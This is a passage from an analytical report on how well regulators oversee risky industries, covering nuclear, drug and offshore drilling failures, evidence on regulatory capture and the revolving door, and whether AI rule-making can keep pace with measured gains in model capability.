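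NRC inspectors had seen signs of the leak two years earlier, including a plant report of rust-coloured deposits on the lid, but didn't understand them. The later delay was more like the forbearance that kept insolvent thrifts open. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to it largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's chairman rejected this, saying staff had judged the risk acceptable. FirstEnergy had also given the agency misleading information about its inspections, and later paid $28 million to avoid prosecution. The NRC had trouble with all of the first three tests, even though it had staff at the plant every day.

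Japan's nuclear regulator failed more completely. In March 2011 an earthquake cut off outside power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant, and a tsunami then flooded its backup generators. Three reactors melted down. A commission appointed by the Japanese parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was "manmade" and blamed collusion between the government, the regulator and the plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). The regulator was part of the ministry responsible for promoting nuclear power. Both it and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could cut off all power at the plant, but in the five years before the accident the regulator did not order TEPCO to act. The commission called this regulatory capture, and said that TEPCO's greater expertise had helped it get its way.

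The American safety record looks good but shows less than it seems to. No American power reactor has melted down since the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. Since then, the country's reactors have run for a total of about 4,500 years. When an event has not happened in *n* trials, statisticians can put a rough upper limit on how common it is:

highest plausible rate ≈ 3 ÷ *n* = 3 ÷ 4,500 = 1 in 1,500 per reactor per year.

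The NRC's target for the risk of serious damage to a reactor core is less than 1 in 10,000 per reactor per year. Four decades of US operation without a meltdown are consistent with meeting that target, but also with a risk six times as high. *The Aviation Paradox* (Downer 2016) argues that engineers can know how reliable jetliners are because large fleets of similar planes fly constantly and designs change slowly. There are far fewer reactors, and they differ more from one another, so regulators must rely on calculations that they can't check properly against experience.

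The NRC's critics more often complain that it is too strict. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to decide on new reactors within 18 months of an application, arguing that it had guarded against remote risks without regard to the cost. Only two reactors that it authorised after 1978 have entered commercial service, both at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. They took seven years longer than planned and cost more than $30 billion, about twice the original estimate.

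Regulation explains only part of these costs. In 2020, Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues found that "soft" costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the rise in American nuclear construction costs between 1976 and 1987. The cost of a containment building, the thick shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, but safety rules accounted for only part of the increase. Vogtle also suffered from unfinished designs, faulty work and the bankruptcy of its main contractor. The critics still have a good argument that delay can kill people. When Japan shut down its other reactors after Fukushima, electricity prices rose and people heated their homes less. Matthew Neidell and colleagues estimated that the resulting deaths from cold outnumbered the deaths from the accident.

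### Medicines

A drug company can't sell a new medicine in the United States until it has convinced the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective. Congress required proof of safety in 1938, after a liquid antibiotic made with a poisonous solvent killed more than 100 people. It added proof of effectiveness in 1962. Companies normally test a drug on small groups first, then on hundreds or thousands of patients. In most of the larger trials, patients are randomly assigned to get either the drug or a placebo or existing treatment. The company runs the trials, but the FDA can influence their design beforehand and reanalyse the data afterwards.

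The 1962 law followed one of the few regulatory successes that the public could see. Thalidomide, a sedative sold widely in Europe, caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 babies. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, had repeatedly refused to approve it because she found the safety evidence inadequate. The United States had only 17 known cases, even though American doctors had handed out samples. The public could see this success because other countries had allowed the drug to be sold.

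Since 1992 drug companies have paid the FDA a fee for each application, now more than $4 million for a typical new drug. Fees cover roughly two-thirds of the cost of the agency's work on human medicines. In return, the FDA promises to review most applications by a deadline. Companies pay whether or not the agency approves the drug, which reduces the risk of capture. The deadlines are more worrying. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later, though the FDA disputed some of their data.

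The painkiller Vioxx is the best-known recent failure. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, a trial found that patients taking it had about four times as many heart attacks as those taking an older drug, naproxen. Its maker, Merck, argued that naproxen protected the heart, which the trial couldn't rule out because it had no placebo group. The FDA and Merck took until April 2002 to agree on a new warning label. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004 after another trial showed that it doubled the risk of heart attacks and strokes compared with a placebo. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

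The FDA saw the warning sign within a year of approval but could not be sure what it meant. Outside a trial, nobody can tell whether a particular heart attack came from the drug, so doctors were unlikely to notice the pattern. The agency could withdraw a drug or negotiate with its maker, but it had little power to order a new study or a stronger label once the drug was on sale. Congress gave it both powers in 2007, but only after a major scandal. On the fourth test, learning afterwards, this was still a better result than after most bank failures.

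Economists have measured the harm from slow drug approval more carefully than the harm from caution in most other industries. User fees from drug companies paid for more FDA reviewers, and the typical review time for a standard new drug fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that getting drugs to patients sooner had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs approved in this period and later withdrawn at no more than about 56,000 years, even if faster review caused all of it. If these figures are roughly right, the slow reviews of the 1980s did more harm than the mistakes that came with faster review. But the fees sped up reviews while the standard of proof stayed similar, so the study doesn't show that the FDA should accept weaker evidence.

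The FDA's usual standard gives a useless drug about a 2.5 percent chance of passing a trial. In 2019, Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat weighed the harm of approving a useless drug against the harm of rejecting a good one. They calculated that the best chance to allow was between 24 and 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and between 1.2 and 1.5 percent for prostate cancer, which is stricter than the current standard. The same regulator can therefore be too cautious about one disease and too lax about another.

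### Offshore drilling

Before 2010, the Minerals Management Service (MMS), part of the Department of the Interior, leased areas of the seabed to oil companies, collected billions of dollars a year from them in royalties and other payments, and policed the safety of their rigs. Strict safety inspections could slow drilling, which would reduce the revenue the agency collected.

On April 20, 2010, gas and oil burst from a well in the Gulf of Mexico that BP was preparing to close temporarily. An explosion killed 11 workers on the Deepwater Horizon rig, and the well leaked for 87 days. A presidential commission blamed a series of mistakes by BP and its contractors. The most important was that workers misread a pressure test that should have shown them the cement at the bottom of the well had failed. The rules of the Minerals Management Service (MMS), which regulated offshore drilling, didn't require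 that test or explain how to carry it out. The agency had received BP's plan for closing the well and approved it the same day.

MMS could see little of what happened on the rigs. It had about 55 inspectors for some 3,000 installations in the Gulf, and they often lacked the training to question what companies told them. Blowout preventers are stacks of valves and blades on the seabed that should seal a well in an emergency. In the early 2000s, studies that MMS had commissioned cast doubt on whether the blades could cut through drill pipe under real conditions, but the agency did little in response. In 1991 it had also considered requiring companies to adopt a formal safety management system, but it left the matter to a voluntary industry standard until after the spill.

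Some MMS employees had also accepted gifts and hospitality from oil companies, a crude form of regulatory capture. The gifts and hospitality don't explain the missing rules, which the commission attributed mainly to a lack of money and expertise and to pressure to raise revenue. By October 2011 the Department of the Interior had split MMS into separate bodies for leasing, revenue and safety.

Britain had separated these roles earlier, after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. It moved offshore safety from the energy department to its general workplace safety agency. It also made each operator submit a "safety case", a documented argument that its installation was safe, for the regulator to accept or reject. The presidential commission found that from 2004 to 2009 the death rate per hour worked was more than four times as high in American waters as in European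 ones, although many of the same companies worked in both. This comparison is better evidence than a single disaster because it partly controls for differences between companies. But most offshore deaths come from accidents such as falls and helicopter crashes, and a regulator that is good at preventing those may not be good at preventing blowouts.

After the Gulf spill, the government also stopped deepwater drilling there for about five months, and its own economists estimated that the pause temporarily eliminated 8,000 to 12,000 jobs. Nobody can yet say whether the new structure has made another large blowout less likely, because such accidents were rare even under the old one.

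### Conditions that go with success

The record in these industries only partly resembles banking's. Like bank regulators, regulators of aircraft and reactors acted too slowly on dangers they knew about, as the FAA did after the first 737 MAX crash, the NRC at Davis-Besse and Japan's regulator before Fukushima. MMS, the offshore drilling regulator, had at least been warned about blowout preventers. But regulators in these industries had more trouble seeing and understanding the danger than bank regulators did in most bank failures. The FAA did not know about the redesign of MCAS, and the FDA could not tell at first whether Vioxx was causing heart attacks or naproxen was preventing them.

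The table compares the four industries on conditions that might help a regulator succeed. It shows those conditions in the United States before any reforms that followed the failures above.

| Condition | Aviation | Nuclear power | Medicines | Offshore drilling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast and visible feedback | Strong: crashes are public, and airlines make almost 40 million flights a year | Weak: accidents are too rare to show whether the plants are safe enough | Weak for side effects that are delayed or resemble common illnesses | Mixed: injuries are obvious, but large blowouts are rare |
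| Independent accident investigation | Strong: a permanent board separate from the regulator | Partial: special commissions after disasters | Weak: the FDA monitors drugs that it approved | Partial: special commissions after disasters |
| Proof required before use | Strong, though the firm's staff do much of the checking | Strong, but based mainly on calculation | Strong: trials on patients | Weak: quick permits with little testing |
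| Firms share the loss from accidents | Strong: a crash can ruin sales of a model | Strong: every operator must help pay for a major accident | Partial: lawsuits and lost sales come later | Partial: BP paid about $65 billion, but a smaller firm could have gone bankrupt |
| Stable technology | Mostly: designs change slowly | Mostly, for existing plants | Weak for drugs, strong for methods of testing them | Weak: companies moved quickly into deeper water |

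Aviation has the best measured safety record and meets the most conditions, while offshore drilling meets the fewest and had the worst American disaster. The 737 MAX partly fits this pattern, because MCAS was new technology in an old design and had not been fully proven safe before use. Medicines are an exception. Every new drug is unfamiliar, but a trial can show whether patients do better or worse on it even when nobody fully understands how it works. A reliable way to test new products may therefore make up for the lack of a stable one.

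The conditions also depend on one another. Fast feedback helps little if nobody investigates accidents and publishes the results. IATA found that countries had completed only 63 percent of the accident reports that international rules required for 2019–2023, and 19 percent in Africa, the region with the highest accident rate. Making firms share the loss works less well when the loss is huge and unlikely. Every American nuclear operator must contribute up to about $160 million per reactor after a major accident anywhere in the country, which gives operators a reason to watch one another. But the damage could far exceed the fund, and FirstEnergy put off its inspection despite this incentive.

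All of this is weak evidence. With four industries and five conditions, it is easy to find a pattern by luck. Suppose that two of the industries count as successes, and that a coin toss decides whether each condition holds in each industry. The chance that a given condition will match the successes exactly is 1 in 16, so

chance that at least one of five matches = 1 − (15/16)⁵ ≈ 28%.

The real conditions fit about three of the four industries, and if we accept three matches as enough, the chance rises to 85 percent.

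The real comparison is weaker still, because these industries are not a random sample. They are the ones people cite in arguments about oversight, usually because of a famous disaster or, with aviation, a famous success. People proposed conditions such as independent investigation partly because aviation had them, so aviation is not a fair test of whether they work. The entries in the table are also matters of judgement. Someone who thought the NRC far too strict would not count nuclear power as a success, whatever its accident record. Comparisons within an industry, such as the one between American and European waters, deserve more weight, but there are few of them.

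## What career records and interviews show about regulatory capture

Investigators blamed regulatory capture for the Fukushima accident and partly for the 737 MAX crashes. But a regulator that lacks knowledge or staff can make the same mistakes as a captured one. Researchers have therefore tried to define capture more precisely and to look for it in officials' ordinary decisions as well as those that came before disasters.

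### Definitions and proof

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries usually acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. Suppose a rule moves $100 million a year from 50 million customers to five firms. Each customer loses $2 and has little reason to complain to a politician, while each firm gains $20 million and can afford lobbyists. Stigler expected firms to use this advantage partly to keep out competitors. One of his examples was the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new airlines onto the main American routes since its creation in 1938.

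The regulator in Stigler's example was too strict with newcomers, whereas critics of bank supervisors usually complain that they are too lenient. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the Harvard scholars who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, use a broader definition that covers both. They distinguish two degrees of capture. Under strong capture, the public would be better off with no regulation at all, or with a completely new policy and agency. Under weak capture, the industry's influence makes regulation worse, but the public is still better off than it would be without regulation. People who oppose a new regulator because firms might capture it usually assume strong capture.

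Carpenter also sets a demanding standard of proof. A researcher must first say what the public interest required, in terms that others can dispute. She must then show that policy moved away from it and towards what the industry wanted. Finally, she must show that the industry sought the change and did something that could plausibly have caused it. Inquiries after disasters often provide good evidence that a policy was bad but much less evidence of what caused the policy.

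The law professor James Kwak added the idea of cultural capture, which needs no material reward. He argued that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they identify with, consider higher in status, or know socially. An examiner who admires a bank's executives may sincerely come to believe that the bank's risks are under control. Cultural capture is plausible but hard to prove, because from the outside it looks like an honest opinion.

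There are at least three other explanations for a lenient decision, and each should leave a somewhat different pattern.

| Explanation | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Capture | Mistakes favour the industry, especially the firms with most to offer officials |
| Incompetence | Mistakes go in both directions, and some of them hurt the firms |
| Honest disagreement | Officials held the view before they dealt with the industry, and apply it to firms without influence too |
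| Political orders | Strictness changes soon after the leadership does, at many firms at once |

These patterns can overlap. Incompetent officials may look biased toward industry because firms complain mainly about harsh mistakes. Political orders may result from lobbying, in which case the industry has captured the politicians and the agency is only obeying them.

### Lenient or strict on the way to a new job

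The revolving door, the movement of staff between regulators and the firms they oversee, is easier to study than friendship or admiration because people leave records of where they worked. The usual worry is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. In its simplest form, the incentive is

gain from leniency = (chance of a job if lenient − chance if strict) × rise in pay.

If leniency raises an official's chance of getting a job from 5 to 8 percent, and the job pays $100,000 a year more, then leniency is worth an expected $3,000 a year to the official. But employers may prefer officials who have shown they are good at the work. In that case, leniency lowers the chance of getting the job, and an ambitious official has a reason to be strict.

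The best evidence of leniency comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found that American patent examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them. Boult's *Granted patents a result of revolving door* reports that the sample covered more than 10,000 examiners and a million applications, and that about 1,000 of the examiners left to join law firms.

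Several results count against the possibility that examiners simply thought highly of a firm's applications and later wanted to work there. The leniency extended to other firms that an examiner was likely to consider as employers. In an earlier draft, *Effects of Regulatory Capture*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2017) used location to identify these firms. The leniency was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners, and weaker in recessions. The resulting patents were also broader, and later patents cited them less often, which suggests lower quality. In an appendix, Tabakovic and Wollmann report that examiners struck out 1.42 fewer claims per patent for their future employers, though some estimates of this kind are sensitive to extreme cases.

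*The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), by Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, tracks 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices American financial markets, through 284 civil cases about false accounts. Lawyers who later joined firms that defend clients against the SEC tended to be more aggressive, according to Treasury & Risk's *SEC's Revolving Door Poses No Great Problem* (2012). They were more likely to refer a case to the Justice Department or to name a chief executive as a defendant. The overall results fit the idea that lawyers were showing off their skill, although there was also some evidence of leniency.

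The sample contains only cases that the SEC brought. If a lawyer dropped an investigation as a favour to a future employer, that decision would not appear in it. Michael Smallberg of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group, accepted the findings but told The New York Times (*Study Casts Doubt Revolving Door Hurts SEC*) that no single study could track every way the revolving door might affect the agency.

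Evidence on bank regulators is less direct. In *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) used 34,064 CVs of current and former regulators from a professional networking site to compare job moves with the number of severe enforcement actions in each state and year. If officials trade leniency for jobs, fewer of them should leave for the private sector when enforcement is heavy. If banks instead pay for knowledge of complicated rules, more people should join the agencies at such times to learn the rules, and more should leave for jobs that pay for that knowledge. More people did join and more did leave when enforcement was heavy, though the effect on departures was much smaller.

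State totals can't show whether the people who left were the strict ones, and Lucca and colleagues call their evidence "admittedly naïve". It is consistent with the earlier study of federal and state examiners who alternated at the same banks, which found that more state regulators left for private jobs in states with harsher ratings. But even if officials are not lenient, they may benefit from making rules more complicated than necessary, because that raises the market value of their expertise. Duchin, Kalmenovitz and Wang found that regulators who move between the public and private sectors oversee more rules, and more complex ones, and issue more enforcement actions. These findings are evidence against simple leniency, but they could reflect either greater skill or an incentive to make rules complex.

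Shive and Forster (2017), in *The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators*, found that 31 percent of 994 listed financial firms had a former regulator on the board or in senior management. Firms became measurably less risky in the quarter after such a hire, especially when the person came from an agency that monitors financial risk. This suggests that firms were hiring for knowledge of risk management, but a firm that had already decided to be more careful might also hire a former regulator to help. Shive and Forster also found that share prices rose by an average of 0.6 percent, relative to the industry, on the day a hire was announced. Investors might welcome either better management or better connections, so the price rise is consistent with both.

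Reviews of this research have not found a consistent capture effect. *The revolving door* (Zheng) describes a growing number of studies that find no clear effect or find that the revolving door makes regulators more aggressive. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on SEC enforcement staff inconclusive. The effect may depend on what the future employer wants. A firm that files patents gains directly from each lenient decision, and few outsiders notice any one of them. A law firm that defends companies wants someone who can win hard cases, which an SEC lawyer can demonstrate in public lawsuits. Bank examiners fall somewhere in between. A bank would welcome a lenient rating, but that favour is harder for an examiner to deliver because several colleagues review the work. Examiners also have more difficulty showing future employers that they are tough, since their work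 is confidential.

People also bring their attitudes into government. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Good and Bad of the Revolving Door Depend on Context* (2025) cites an argument that the SEC's division heads may expose the agency to cultural bias. Studies that compare officials by their next job would miss this if everyone in the office came to share the same outlook.

### An audit of one bank supervisor

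*Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examines how capture might happen inside a single agency. It covers the part of the OCC that supervises the largest national banks, where about 720 examiners oversaw 20 banks. GAO interviewed 69 employees and read the files of three examinations.

They found that examiners did not have to record the internal debates or conversations with banks that led to important decisions. Examiners also had to delete drafts of key documents. If a manager softened a finding after a call from the bank, the file might not show the original finding or the call. An investigator would then lack the evidence that Carpenter's standard requires, whether or not anything improper had happened.

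From 2015 to 2017, 610 employees left the OCC for reasons other than retirement, and 86 said they were going to a bank, thrift or holding company. Fifty-nine of them had learned of the job through a personal connection or an approach from a bank official. When an examiner joins a bank he recently examined, an examiner from another bank's team is supposed to check his work for signs of favouritism. The OCC carried out 16 such checks in those three years, and one led to a referral to the inspector general for a possible ethics violation. In three other cases, the OCC did not carry out a check, although the departing employee had worked on matters involving the new employer within the past year.

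Sixteen checks, one of which led to a referral, are too few to estimate how common favouritism is. The count could also be too low, because a reviewer who sees only the final documents may not know that an examiner dropped a finding. GAO was looking for weaknesses that banks could exploit, and it did not conclude that banks had captured the OCC. The OCC disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations and agreed with one.

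### Influence on AI policy

AI oversight is too new for long career records to exist, so researchers have relied on interviews and news reports. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) conducted 17 interviews with policy experts in January and February 2024. The experts were mostly American and included current and former congressional staff, academics and people at think tanks. The table shows the channels of influence that came up most often.

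| Channel | Interviews | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies argue that regulation would cost the United States its race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Lobbyists meet officials privately or at dinners |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies fund university labs and supply computing power that academics can't afford |
| Information management | 9 | OpenAI disclosed less about GPT-4 than about earlier models |
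| Status | 7 | Politicians want to be close to "the cool tech CEO" |
| Media capture | 7 | Companies pay for articles or host events with news outlets |

Most of the experts did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. Most worried that capture would lead to weak rules or none. They disagreed about the revolving door. Some thought it was not yet a major problem, while others expected it to grow once governments had rules to enforce, because companies would want to hire the people who wrote them. Two experts independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and lobbied for looser treatment under the EU AI Act.

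The counts show which channels experts recognise, but not how well those channels work. An outside expert can describe what a lobbyist asked for, but usually can't tell whether an official would have decided differently without the lobbyist. The interviewer showed each expert a list of channels before asking which mattered most, and the list may have prompted some answers. Wei and colleagues did not choose the experts at random, and they approached nobody who was working for a developer of general-purpose models at the time.

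It is also hard to tell industry influence from sound expert advice. A former congressional staff member said in an interview that technical experts in congressional offices sometimes make the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. Companies fund some of these posts, so the experts in them may be serving their sponsors, but they may also have noticed that a proposal wouldn't work. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher could compare their advice with that of equally skilled staff whose salaries came from elsewhere.

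In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) used news reports instead. They drew up a list of 27 "capture mechanisms" and found 249 instances of them in 100 articles. The most common types involved shaping public debate or getting around existing law. The most common justification, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16 percent of the articles.

The results depend heavily on which articles the researchers read. They took 25 from a collection that members of their own group had shared, and 75 from Reuters coverage around AI summits and the negotiations over the EU AI Act. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the first set but 3 percent of the second. Lobbying probably took place during the events Reuters covered, but a short news story about a summit may not mention it, so press coverage is a poor guide to how common each tactic is.

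The coding also required a lot of judgement. Two people read each article independently. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles and had none in common for 35, then settled their differences by discussion. Some of the mechanisms, such as exaggerating what a product can do or complaining about unfair rules, need not affect a regulator at all. Birhane and colleagues call on policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, but they accept that their data don't show whether any tactic changed a regulatory outcome. The study is a useful catalogue of what to investigate. By Carpenter's standard, it provides some evidence of what companies did, but no evidence that policy moved against the public interest as a result.

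### Rules that burden smaller rivals

A different worry, based on Stigler's version of capture, is that large AI developers might welcome regulation because it hurts their competitors. A safety process that costs $5 million a year is 0.05 percent of revenue for a company with $10 billion in sales, but 10 percent for one with $50 million. A large company may also ask the government to make its existing practices compulsory, so that only its rivals have to change. One expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed described this motive.

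Dominant companies could shape AI rules without bribing anyone. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that lawmakers who hurry to regulate AI will turn to these companies for expertise they lack. Brezis and Cariolle found that, among the 20 largest diversified banks in the United States, the top five were more likely to hire the former regulators with the most useful knowledge and connections. If the same happens in AI, the largest developers may also be best at dealing with the rules governments adopt.

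But only three of the 17 interviews touched on using policy to limit competition, and two of those experts doubted that it was happening. One thought that rules would make little difference to newcomers when training a model already cost a billion dollars. The other argued that developers had not yet made their products a commercial success, an argument that has weakened since early 2024. Even *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, accepts that technology companies have rarely lobbied for barriers against competitors in recent decades. It adds that other groups, including doctors, lawyers and media companies whose income AI threatens, might try to capture such a regulator. Capture by these groups would probably make regulation too strict.

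We can partly test these theories by looking at where companies want a law to start applying. A developer that wants to burden small rivals should favour a low threshold, or a licence that every company needs, while one that wants to escape regulation should favour a high threshold. Wei and colleagues report that companies tried to raise the computing threshold in the EU AI Act so that it would cover fewer advanced models. This fits a desire to escape regulation better, though companies differ and may change their position as they grow.

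### Remedies

Agencies most often try to prevent capture by rotating staff. The OCC makes the head of each large-bank team change banks every five years. Team leaders must change positions every ten years, but they can do so by moving to a different subject at the same bank. Rotation should weaken personal ties, but it also loses knowledge, and a new team may hesitate to overturn the ratings it inherits, as happened at Silicon Valley Bank. Rotating inspectors also did not prevent the delay at Davis-Besse.

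Moving examiners out of banks' offices involves a similar trade-off. It might reduce cultural capture, but examiners seem to learn more when they visit in person. American Banker's *Fed faulted for failing to do more to prevent regulatory capture* reported that the OCC planned to move its examiners out of the largest banks, but its new head, Joseph Otting, cancelled the plan in late 2017.

Cooling-off periods restrict what former officials can do. The senior examiner of a large American bank can't take pay from that bank for a year after leaving. Other senior OCC staff can join a bank at once but can't contact the agency on its behalf for a year. The SEC has a similar one-year rule for senior officials. POGO's *Former SEC Enforcer Joins Major Law Firm* points out that a former head of enforcement could still advise his new colleagues behind the scenes. Chicago Booth Review's *Should We Stop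 the Revolving Door?* reports that, over five years, former SEC staff filed 789 notices that they intended to represent clients before the agency, some within days of leaving.

Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, has gone further and called for a lifetime ban on regulators working for institutions they regulated, PBS reports. The career studies suggest that the effect of a ban would depend on the agency. It might make patent examiners stricter, but it could remove one of the reasons SEC lawyers have to be aggressive. Chicago Booth Review's *How “Revolving Doors” between Banks and Regulators Could Improve Oversight* also reports a warning from Lucca and colleagues that restrictions could make it harder to attract and keep the best-educated regulators, who left soonest. In the CVs the economists collected, 88 percent of people who became bank regulators in 1988 stayed for at least three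 years, compared with 64 percent of those who started two decades later. The fall may be somewhat exaggerated, because people with long careers may leave short early jobs off their CVs.

Outside reviews can change an agency's policies. In 2013 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) invited international reviewers to assess its supervision. They questioned why its vision statement included the goal of keeping national banks competitive, and the OCC rewrote the statement that year. By 2016 it reported that it had dealt with all their recommendations. This is evidence that the agency responded to the review, but not that its examiners became more independent.

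According to GAO, the OCC had also carried out seven of the nine recommendations by late 2024, despite its initial objections. Since 2022 its examiners have had to explain in writing why a proposed "matter requiring attention" did not reach the final letter to a bank. Researchers with access to these explanations could eventually check whether examiners drop more findings at banks that later hire them. The agency still refused to systematically track informal recommendations to banks. That gap may matter more now that examiners can raise milder problems only through non-binding observations.

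For AI, Wei and colleagues put more weight on giving governments and independent groups their own technical experts, so they depend less on what companies tell them. They also suggest disclosure of lobbying and stricter checks on officials who leave for AI companies. Most of the experts doubted that disclosure would be enough, and many thought little could be done about cultural capture.

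## Whether regulators keep pace with technical change

A regulator can be free of capture and still fall behind the industry it oversees. The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than regulators' rules and skills. Economists made this complaint about banking long before it became a common argument about AI. Tarullo cites a 1989 article in which Edward Kane described "recognition lags" among supervisors, who need time to work out how a financial innovation changes a bank's risks.

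Rule-making is the slowest thing regulators do. They can supervise firms or respond to an emergency much faster, but people who expect AI to outpace its regulators usually point to how long governments take to write rules.

### How long rules take

The Basel Committee published a draft of its first capital rules in December 1987, agreed on them the next July and gave banks until the end of 1992 to comply. The second set took longer. The committee first proposed it in June 1999, and the American version took effect in April 2008, after the financial crisis had begun. That crisis sped up the third set, which the committee proposed in December 2009 and American regulators began applying to the largest banks in January 2014.

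The last part of the third set has been the slowest. The committee agreed on it in December 2017, but American regulators did not propose their version until July 2023. That version would have raised the total capital that large banks needed by about 16 percent. Banks campaigned hard against it, and the agencies never adopted it. In 2026, under new leaders, the agencies proposed a new version that would slightly lower the requirements. By then, more than eight years had passed since the international agreement. Technology had little to do with the delay, since the agencies had a complete draft in 2023 and the dispute was over how strict it should be.

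Technical work caused more of the delay in a stock market case. On May 6, 2010, American share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered most of the loss within the hour, in what became known as the flash crash. The SEC had no single record of orders across all the exchanges, so it and the futures regulator needed almost five months to publish an explanation. The SEC proposed such a record, the consolidated audit trail, within three weeks of the crash. It adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges then replaced their first contractor after it missed deadlines, and brokers did not begin reporting share trades to the system until June 2020, ten years after the crash.

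AI technology changed while EU lawmakers were still drafting the AI Act. The European Commission's proposal of April 2021 sorted AI systems by use, with the most demanding rules for areas such as hiring and credit scoring. It had no separate rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and lawmakers added a chapter on such models before reaching a deal in December 2023. Developers' duties under that chapter began to apply in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine them followed a year later. Most of the rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, partly because the technical standards that companies were meant to follow were not ready.

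The slow process also had an advantage. If the EU had passed the AI Act in early 2022, it would have taken effect sooner but without the chapter on general-purpose models, the part that now matters most for frontier AI developers.

### How many doublings fit into one rule

To compare these delays with the speed of AI, we need a measure of AI progress. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a group that evaluates AI models, proposed one in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and gave the same tasks to AI models. For each model they estimated a "time horizon", which is how long people take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. They found that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated that it had doubled about every four months since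 2023.

The number of doublings during a rule's development is then

doublings = length of the rule cycle ÷ doubling time.

The table measures the time from the first formal proposal to the date the rule first applied. For the AI Act's high-risk rules, it uses the latest date in the Commission's proposed postponement.

| Rule | Period | Months | Doublings at 7 months each | Doublings at 4 months each |
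|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Basel rules | December 1987 to December 1992 | 60 | 9 | 15 |
| Second Basel rules, United States | June 1999 to April 2008 | 106 | 15 | 27 |
| Third Basel rules, United States | December 2009 to January 2014 | 49 | 7 | 12 |
| Audit trail for share trades | May 2010 to June 2020 | 121 | 17 | 30 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2025 | 51 | 7 | 13 |
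| AI Act, high-risk uses | April 2021 to December 2027 | 79 | 11 | 20 |

We can check the AI Act's figure for general-purpose models against what happened. When the Commission made its proposal, the leading public model was GPT-3, with a time horizon of about nine seconds by METR's estimate. In the month when the rules for general-purpose models began to apply, OpenAI released GPT-5, which METR put at 2 hours and 17 minutes:

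8,220 seconds ÷ 9 seconds ≈ 913 ≈ 2^9.8.

The time horizon therefore doubled almost ten times between the proposal and the first application of the rules.

Banks change much more slowly, at least in size. The assets of the five largest American bank groups grew from $2.3 trillion in 1999 to $13.2 trillion in 2024, doubling about once a decade. The nine-year cycle of the second Basel rules was shorter than one doubling. Size is a crude measure of how hard a bank is to oversee, and some products spread far faster than banks grow. But bank regulators have never had to write rules for an industry whose basic abilities doubled several times a year, so we can't tell from their record whether rules written at the usual speed would work for one.

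Counting doublings also exaggerates the problem. A model with a longer time horizon can do more, but it is not necessarily more dangerous in the same proportion. Most of METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and a model that succeeds half the time is not reliable enough for many uses.

Some rules age better than others. A duty to report serious incidents makes as much sense after large technical advances as before them, but a numerical threshold may not. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 computing operations to train it, and a more efficient training method could produce an equally capable model below that line. The drafters expected this and let the Commission change the threshold without a new law. Rules can also become outdated without new technology. The exemption for short credit lines in the first Basel rules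 stopped working because banks rewrote their contracts.

### Emergency action and supervision

The same flash crash that led to a ten-year project also led to a much faster response. Exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. Five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial of "circuit breakers", which paused trading in a large company's shares if the price moved by 10 percent within five minutes. The agency could act before it knew what had caused the crash because exchanges could already halt trading and a short unnecessary pause would do little harm.

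Regulators were faster still in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank closed on a Friday. By Sunday evening, the Treasury, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC had guaranteed all deposits there and at Signature Bank, and had announced a new lending programme for other banks. Tarullo describes these steps as extraordinary measures to stop the panic from spreading to other mid-sized banks.

In both cases officials had powers they could use immediately, and they could partly reverse the harm. Cancelling a trade returns the seller to roughly his earlier position, and a guarantee replaces a depositor's money. Emergency powers help less when the harm is permanent, as it was for the passengers killed in the second 737 MAX crash, which happened while the FAA was waiting for a software fix.

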